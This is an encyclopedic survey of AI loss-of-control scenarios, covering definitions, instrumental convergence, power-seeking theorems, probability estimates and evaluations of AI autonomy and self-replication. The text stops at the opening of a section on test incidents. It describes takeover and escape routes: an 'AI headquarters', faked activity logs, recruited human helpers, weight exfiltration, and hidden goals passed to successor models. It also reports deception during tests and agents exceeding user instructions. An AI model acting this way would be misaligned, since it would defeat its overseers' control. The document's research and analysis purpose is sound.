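# Loss of human control as a scenario: could an AI system outlast its operators and reshape the world?

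## What the scenario says, and what counts as losing control

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. The worry is older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from that idea and ask what happens when the dependence weakens. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good took up the subject in the early decades of computing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that require assessment, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues,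 2026).

Most of this literature ends at the moment when people lose. A longer version of the scenario carries on past that moment, to a machine system that outlives its operators and rearranges the planet. "Operators" here means everyone who runs, maintains, instructs or can stop an AI system, down to the electricians who keep its power on. The scenario makes five claims:

1. An AI system pursues something its operators did not want.
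2. They cannot stop it.
3. They are then gone.
4. The system keeps itself running without them.
5. It grows, and reshapes the world for its own ends.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A system that pursues unintended objectives is misaligned, but Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safety measures might still keep it under control. People might lose control permanently and all survive. Everyone might die and the data centres shut down a week later. Accepting the first two claims therefore doesn't yet give a reader reason to believe the last two, which depend on mines, power stations and spare parts.

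Nor does control slip away only through misalignment. A plain malfunction could do it, or a person could instruct a system to escape oversight.

### Three ways for people to be gone

"Gone" is the least precise word in the chain. On the simplest reading, the AI system killed the people, so it had some control over the timing and could prepare. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued in January 2026 that AI systems would have to be able to do without people before killing the last of them, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". A system that miscalculated, or that did not need to survive to achieve its goal, might not wait. The test on this reading is whether a system could become fully independent while people were still around to notice and interfere.

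People might also survive but no longer command the armies, run the grid or decide what the factories make. The AI systems could then still rely on human labor, which would remove much of the engineering problem. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical jobs. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a later discussion between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, considers an extreme form of this, in which people with cameras and earpieces follow an AI model's instructions. To stay in control, the system would have to keep enough people working and prevent them from taking back power.

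Or the people might be absent for reasons unrelated to AI. Cotra's example is a "super-plague". This version doesn't depend on the first two claims, because people need not lose a struggle with a machine and the AI need not be misaligned. But the machines would have no time to prepare. They would have only the robots, factories and fuel that existed on the day, so testing this version means taking an inventory of those.

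*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined future in which the first two readings occur in reverse order. A pair of AI systems becomes a government and wins a world war against the people who reject it. The survivors live pleasantly under its rule but no longer have the power to investigate what it does, so they don't notice when it builds a fleet of robots and uses them to create an economy that doesn't need people. The systems then begin to harvest living matter, including people, for building material and fuel. The story is not evidence that any of these steps is feasible, but it does meet Cotra's condition, because the systems build the robots before they harvest people.

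### Definitions and grades

The term "loss of control" is still unsettled. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date", and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting loss of control.

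Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Twelve were concrete enough for their economic cost to be estimated. They plotted these twelve by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the plot to define three grades of loss of control.

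Deviation covers small harms that people can easily contain. In one case, a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit of this grade at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from an American assessment of national risks. They found that none of the twelve scenarios fell below this limit, and they conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control.

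Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great expense. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall into this category. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports barely function until people eventually take the systems offline. Strict loss of control means events that are permanent and of the greatest severity. The remaining four scenarios are in this category, and all involve human extinction.

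Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the plot because persistence was hard to put a dollar value on, so every point falls on one diagonal. The plot therefore can't represent an event that does modest harm but can never be undone. The researchers also left out human disempowerment because its outcome was too uncertain, which excludes the case in which people survive but hold no positions that matter.

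*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as the point at which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unintended outcomes. Its scale of warning levels runs from 0 to 5 as evidence builds up. At level 1, researchers see worrying behaviour only in experiments. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in products, and at level 4, incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm. At level 5, the control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work, though the paper still describes "limited containment options" rather than none.

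They also separate losing control *of* AI, where a system gets past its safety measures, from losing control *to* AI, where people gradually hand over their decisions. Other authors make roughly the same distinction between active and passive loss of control. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes both in its definition of loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, concentrates on the active kind. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which at least one general-purpose AI system runs "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree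 on whether this will ever happen. Some consider extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that the necessary abilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The word "anyone" sets a higher bar than the think tank's "operator", because a company may lose control of a model while the utility that supplies the data centre can still cut the power. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. On their account, a party that ceases to exist has lost control completely, so the plague would count even if it left machines running with no human or AI in charge.

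Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates the two cases in Bengio and colleagues' definition, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. People need a plan for containment and recovery in the first case, but no such plan can help in the second, where only work done beforehand is useful. He adds that even if regaining control is impossible, humanity might live on at the margins indefinitely rather than go extinct.

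The five-claim scenario therefore requires Strict loss of control if the AI system kills its operators, or Gruetzemacher's impossible case if it permanently shuts them out. Bounded loss of control is too weak because people regain control of their systems in those events, although Stix and colleagues allow that an event might begin in one grade and cascade into another. If a plague kills the people instead, the scenario doesn't require any grade of loss of control.

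Strict loss of control measures harm to people and leaves open what happens to the AI system. If an AI system released a pathogen that killed everyone, the event would count as Strict even if the last server failed the following month. The second half of the scenario therefore needs a different concept.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra wanted a milestone less open to dispute than "artificial general intelligence", a term people apply to very different machines. She proposed a self-sufficient AI population, which is a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that could keep producing new copies of the AIs indefinitely even if all of humanity "suddenly dropped dead". The infrastructure includes the chips the systems run on, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. By "indefinitely" she means until they approach hard physical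 limits.

Ability alone does not meet this definition. AI systems could be clever enough to run every power station on Earth while people still did the building and repairs by hand. If those people died, the systems might not be able to build and place enough robots before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that they might find a way around the problem. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition because she expects companies to automate the whole chain soon after it becomes possible. Lee doubts this, and their forecasts differ by decades.

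She also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. She is therefore interested in weaker milestones, such as ones based on how many people a given population of AI systems would need and whether those people would have to be experts or could just follow directions.

### Surviving, maintaining, growing

Three degrees of independence are easily confused. In the first, an AI system might survive for a time on the hardware, fuel and spare parts that people left behind. It makes nothing new, and it lasts until something fails that it cannot repair or do without.

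Maintaining itself indefinitely is a far larger undertaking, even for a system that never grows, because chips, transformers, pumps and roofs all wear out. Cotra compares the work to a living body's constant fight against decay, with swarms of robots to repair and eventually replace the equipment. The system would therefore need a working industry behind it. Gruetzemacher gives a rough idea of that industry's extent when he lists what people would have to attack to contain a rogue system: data centres, networks, robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. He argues that an AI system needs all five to function at global scale, though some might be enough to keep it running locally. With the operators gone, the system would have to maintain whichever of these it relied on.

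Growth would add to these demands. New copies need new chips, and making those takes high-purity quartz from specialised mines, silicon wafers, lithography machines to etch them, buildings and more power. Over many doublings the system would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry. Reshaping the world requires physical growth of this kind. A rising number of copies wouldn't prove that such growth was happening because, as Cotra notes, AI systems could at first run more copies on the same machines by making their software more efficient.

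Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires a system to both maintain itself and grow. A system that kept itself going for a thousand years at a constant size would have outlasted its operators by any ordinary standard, but it would not meet her definition.

Some claims of independence concern only money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines its subject as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources for its own operation and needs no ongoing human participation. Such an agent pays for its computing and storage out of what it earns. Early versions exist. The Singapore AI Safety Institute cites agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. But the money buys the work of people at the data centre and the power company, and the agent still depends on them. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human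 help. It too depends on people, as long as they built those computers and still supply the power. Software like this may be very hard for its owner to switch off, but if everyone died, it would run only until the machines stopped working.

In the model that Lo and Zhao built from Butler's conjecture, what happens to people depends heavily on how independent the AI systems are. The human and AI populations affect each other's growth, and the AI systems suffer shared failures from which they must be restored. When only people can restore them, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI systems, so their harmful influence fades, and under the model's assumptions they never drive the number of people to zero. Once the AI systems can grow without people, that protection is gone, and the feedback between the two populations can reinforce human growth or human decline.

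## The argument that people could lose control of an AI system

The first two claims of the scenario, that an AI system pursues something its operators did not want and that they cannot stop it, rest on an argument that philosophers and computer scientists have been refining since about 2008. It has four premises:

1. Developers will build capable AI systems that make and carry out plans.
2. Training may give some of these systems goals that nobody intended.
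3. Most goals make it useful to stay switched on and to gain resources.
4. Systems like this could defeat people's attempts to correct them.

The argument doesn't require an AI system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

### Systems that plan

Joseph Carlsmith gave one of the most detailed versions of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans, using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. A chess program doesn't meet this second condition, because it plans with a model of the board alone.

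Carlsmith expected companies to want such systems because planning helps with so many tasks. His main doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do the same work without any of them planning. That doubt has weakened since 2021. Leading developers now say publicly that they use AI systems extensively for work their own researchers and engineers used to do, according to Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026).

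### Goals nobody intended

Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence does not guarantee that an AI system will share people's goals, even if it understands them. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction and planning, can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant system could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The thesis is a claim about what is possible and does not establish how likely anyone is to build such a system.

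Carlsmith argues that an AI system may end up with objectives its developers didn't intend. In machine learning, developers search for a system that performs well on something they can measure, rather than writing its objectives themselves. They neither directly control nor understand what it ends up pursuing. The measure may not capture what they want. Even if it does, training may favour a system whose actual objective only happened to produce the right behaviour during training.

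He still thought this problem was more likely than not to be manageable. A system needs to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, and its developer can also restrict its abilities and access. Penalising visible power-seeking during training might greatly reduce the problem. Ordinary testing should expose many of the remaining faults, unless the system behaves well in order to get deployed. For that deception to work, the system must have goals that extend beyond the test and something to gain from deployment, and the testers must fail to notice.

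It also requires a system to know some things about itself. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so a test that finds no problems is now weaker evidence of safety than it was when Carlsmith wrote.

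### Why most goals would favour survival and resources

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". These tendencies, which he called drives, include self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources.

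Bostrom put the idea in its standard form. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. He argued that some instrumental goals help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, and he named five. An agent has a reason to preserve itself, because if it still exists next year it can keep working on its goal. It has a reason to stop anyone from changing its present goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. Better reasoning improves its decisions, better technology lets it do more with the same inputs, and more matter and energy let it build more of whatever it needs, including backups and defences. The pi calculator therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and to take over other computers, though nobody gave it either aim.

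Giving an AI system a modest goal offers less protection than it seems to. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as it had nothing better to do and the effort did not set back its goal.

But Bostrom also qualified nearly every item on the list. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect one particular copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need to be cleverer itself. It might alter its own goals to make a promise believable. And an agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may use up more than it gains. He also disliked the word "drive", since people can do something, such as filing their tax returns, to avoid trouble later without having an urge to do it.

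### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Critics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador have suggested that such fears project human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

Turner and colleagues used Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes choices over time. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They held the environment fixed and asked what optimal policies have in common as the reward function varies.

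They defined the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect under reward function R if it starts in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent did not choose where it started. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

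The proof works by swapping rewards among states. If an agent can settle permanently in any of three states, one of which is shutdown, three different rewards can be assigned to those states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of these assignments, and an optimal agent avoids it in the other four. With a thousand such states, the agent would avoid shutdown in 999 of every thousand assignments.

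The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. Each reward function that favours the smaller set can be paired with a rearranged version that favours the larger, so at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In Pac-Man, avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

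Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must choose optimally, which even superhuman trained systems rarely do in complex settings, and it must see the whole state of its world. The version that covers shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so rewards that last only a limited time don't affect its choices. The claim about "most" reward functions gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, whereas developers try to specify a good one. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

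Turner later relaxed the first assumption. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal agents to many decision procedures that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that trained systems will tend to seek power for most reward functions "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". That condition may not hold, because developers may use a reward to shape a system without producing one that pursues that reward.

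### Gallow's objection

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), used decision theory to examine Bostrom's list and found little support for most of it. He first argues that the reasoning behind the list has a gap, because something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't likely to pursue it because he values the money less than the time it would take. Similarly, a superintelligent agent that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

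Gallow then imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. No outcome is expected to please the agent more than any other, and knowing how much it likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much it likes the others. He also counts the agent's choice as part of each outcome, which he says many formal treatments, including Turner and colleagues', leave out. For example, an agent might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize a data centre. On these assumptions, random desires are equally likely to favour seizing the data centre or leaving it alone.

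With three or more options, some acts can become likelier than others. Gallow finds a bias towards acts with more certain results, a bias in many decisions towards keeping one's present desires, and a bias towards choices that lead to further choices. The last resembles power-seeking, but he shows that it can favour acts that risk the agent's survival. In his example, an agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Random desires tend to favour the roulette because more of the possible plans begin that way. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

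Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

Developers train systems to get results, such as working software, rather than picking goals at random in either Turner's way or Gallow's. A system that cares about results and very little about how it gets them is closer to Turner's agent than to Gallow's. A system with one short errand is closer to the milk delivery. The premise is therefore strongest for open-ended, long-term goals, and Bostrom assumed a goal that extends into the future when he argued that AI systems would tend to preserve themselves. Gallow recommends empirical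 work on what desires AI systems are likely to have, if any.

### Whether people could still win

An AI system with a reason to resist correction might try and fail. A common argument that it would succeed is based on an analogy with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

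Bostrom and others have imagined a system so far beyond human intelligence that it could invent decisive weapons or manipulate anyone. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems of only human ability could defeat humanity through their numbers. Training a model takes far more computing than running one. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing used for training could then provide 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

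The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on each machine. To survive an attempt to switch them off, they would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they control the servers. They might recruit people to rent one for them, or fake records of their activity so that a company believed its machines were doing the company's work. From there they could build or take over military equipment.

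The exact number of copies doesn't matter much, since there would still be about 30 million if each cost ten times as much to run. Karnofsky's larger assumption is that the copies all want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. He stipulates this to ask what would happen next. If they had conflicting aims, or if many of them sided with people, we could infer little from their number. The argument also relies on the AIs having human allies and factories during the takeover. Whether they could do without those people afterwards is a separate question.

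Apollo Research's threat map, published in June 2026, covers highly capable AI systems that do AI research inside a company, where they already have computers and a legitimate reason to use them. The systems it considers have unintended goals and tend to pursue them covertly. Such a system might pass its goals on to the next model it helped to build, and developers could then lose control of a more capable successor. The map includes only routes in which the AI system carries out the steps itself, and it doesn't assume that the system performs every step perfectly or escapes detection. Apollo notes that company leaders have spoken of automating individual researchers by 2028. Because the map takes the hidden goals as given, it shows how control might fail but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

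### Carlsmith's estimate, worked through

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and guessed the probability that each would be true by 2070 if the ones before it were. In 2023 he published *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which gives the answers of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) recruited by the company Good Judgment.

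| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
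| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities for six premises to get 0.051 (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). The last premise, that people permanently losing power would be an existential catastrophe, is largely a value judgement, because he defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Without that premise, the chance that people permanently lose power is 5.4% on Carlsmith's numbers and about 0.5% on the superforecasters'.

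The total changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. A reader who thinks that progress since 2021 has settled the first premise can raise its probability to 100%, which makes Carlsmith's total 7.9%. Replacing only his 40% for permanent loss of power with the superforecasters' 5% lowers his original total to 0.6%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether such systems would arrive and how hard they would be to align, but far more optimistic that people would prevent the first great failure or recover from it.

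Carlsmith called his figure "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high values for every premise, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

A known weakness of multiplying guesses like this is that people hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the product too far. They may also fail to imagine how the world would look if all the earlier premises had come true. When the superforecasters estimated the whole argument directly, they put it at 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. Carlsmith regrouped his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%, though he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises by then. He also regards the product as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

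Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calling 5% "much too low". In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects to Carlsmith's framing, which lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland would instead ask what must go right for people to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and he suspects this would produce higher estimates of the risk.

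### Institutions that stop needing people

The four premises describe a contest between people and a system that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route in which no AI system has to deceive or defeat anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives people influence even where they have no vote, because they can strike, leave or refuse to fight.

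As AI systems take over people's work, institutions have less reason to accommodate people. A company that involves a person in every decision may lose to a faster rival that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content. Trouble in one institution can spread to others, since money from an automated economy can buy political influence, and governments can then write rules that favour further automation. People as a whole might lose the ability to change course even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

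This is roughly what Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call losing control to AI. It doesn't need the second or third premise, so Gallow's objection doesn't apply to it. Its weak point is the assumption that people will fail to act while they still can. People would start with the votes, the property and the law on their side, and they could tax the automated companies or reserve decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those protections depend on the same institutions that are losing their reasons to respond to people.

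In this scenario, companies and governments would build the robots and automated factories for ordinary commercial and military reasons, before anyone noticed a loss of control. In Karnofsky's version, the AI systems have to acquire much of that equipment by stealth or force.

### The sceptical case

Some of Carlsmith's doubts concern his argument as a whole rather than any single premise. The scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future of this type are generally wrong. He mostly discusses it with people who already worry about it. The superforecasters' numbers made him somewhat more sceptical of his view, although their written arguments had little effect on him.

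Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a more thorough alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly however fast the models improve. They also distinguish capability from power, since even a very capable system has no authority to move money or operate machinery unless someone grants it. Engineers have long known how to limit a powerful system without knowing its goals, by restricting its permissions, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. An AI system would also be competing with people who have AI tools of their own.

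Narayanan and Kapoor think the stock example of a machine that pursues a careless instruction to a disastrous extreme is unrealistic, because a system that misread instructions so badly would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction holds, persuasion looks much weaker as one of the main ways for an AI system to recruit allies.

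The point about small jobs is convincing for incompetent systems but less so for capable ones. Bostrom described an agent that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal, then turns on people when harming them would serve the goal better, so its record on small jobs would be excellent. The market also might not punish every careless developer in time. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to deploy risky systems first and others to follow for fear of falling behind.

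Slow adoption is also a weaker safeguard inside the AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Outside those companies, Bengio and colleagues found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, a faster uptake than the personal computer's. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures by arguing that the number of users shows little about how much work people have handed over to AI.

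Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI adoption takes several decades. Governments would have time to notice a problem and pass laws, but throughout that time companies would have a commercial reason to loosen restrictions on their AI systems and remove human checks that slowed business down.

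## The abilities and behaviour that would have to come first

An AI system that takes control against its operators' wishes must do much more than gradual disempowerment requires of any single system. It must work for weeks or months without help, because people who understood its plan would not assist. It needs money and computers that its developer can't take away, and copies in several places, since a developer can easily switch off a system that runs in only one. It must also hide what it is doing until discovery no longer matters, and be able to resist any attempt to shut it down before then.

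Some routes to loss of control require less of an AI system. The systems in Apollo Research's threat map can already use their company's computers, so they can put off finding their own. A system that acted fast enough also wouldn't have to hide for long.

Researchers study ability and tendency separately. To measure ability, they tell a model to do something, such as copy itself to another machine, and count how often it succeeds. Tendency is what a model does without being asked, and the best evidence of it comes from ordinary use rather than from situations researchers have built to provoke the behaviour. A model might pass every replication test and never try to replicate in years of use.

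### Working for long periods unaided

METR's time horizon is the standard measure of how much a model can do alone. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long a human expert takes to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Task length refers to the human expert's time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may itself work for much less or much more than five hours.

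The first version of the test, from March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to METR (2026). At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Cotra predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative.

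*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held, in seven or eight months models would finish tasks that take a person a working month, and in about twenty months, tasks that take a working year.

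A 50% success rate is low for anything that has to keep going for years. Even a system that succeeded at 99% of its week-long jobs, with independent failures, would have a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.99^52). How much a failure mattered would depend on whether the system could notice and repair it, which a time horizon doesn't directly measure.

The figures for the newest models are also rough. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. But Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success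 on an open-ended research task. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Software suits this kind of measurement because a computer can often check the result. On MirrorCode, a test by METR and the research group Epoch AI, agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR (2026) reported in a review of the field's progress that by June 2026 agents could complete tasks of this sort that would take people weeks.

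Models are worse at choosing which problem to work on, and this is harder to check. In METR's November update, models designed new evaluations for METR's own researchers, who considered none of them useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR now places the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. OpenAI has found a similar gap, with its models doing worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

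Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The six included the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. An AI system running an industry alone would face many problems that nobody had written down as tasks with checkable answers, so this shortfall matters more here than the time horizon in hours.

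### Money, computers and copies

The most detailed breakdown of autonomous replication is *RepliBench*, released in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It divides the problem into four parts. A model has to obtain resources, copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) off its developer's computers, install itself on other computers, and keep running there for a long time. *RepliBench* tests five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

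"RepliBench: Evaluating the Autonomous Replication Capabilities of Language Model Agents" concluded that the models tested did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, though they succeeded at many of the tasks involved. They could set up rented cloud machines, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and other companies run on new customers, and to set up copies that would last.

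The identity checks are a legal and administrative obstacle that a human accomplice could quickly overcome. The AI systems in Karnofsky's imagined scenario get around it by recruiting people to rent a headquarters for them. Researchers have more directly tested whether models can earn money, by having them run small businesses.

Success on *RepliBench* is weaker evidence that a model can replicate than failure is that it can't. UK AISI tested the components of replication one at a time, using simulated payment processors and cloud companies where it could. It argues that a model that can't do all of them probably can't replicate, but doesn't claim that one that can would be able to put them together.

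Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has since tested much of the sequence as a whole. In experiments published in May 2026, it asked models to break into a remote computer, copy a working AI model onto it, start that copy and give it the same task. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with about 6% for Anthropic's leading model a year earlier. Getting a company's own closely guarded weights out of its data centre is a separate step, as is keeping the copies running once someone starts looking for them.

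For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored them. METR asked whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to secure systems and detect intruders. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

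The companies had some influence over this exercise. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions.

### When tests reached the real internet

In the summer of 2026, several companies and UK AISI discovered that models under test had interfered with real computers and people. These events are among the best evidence so far of how models tend to behave, although nobody had planned them as experiments on that question.

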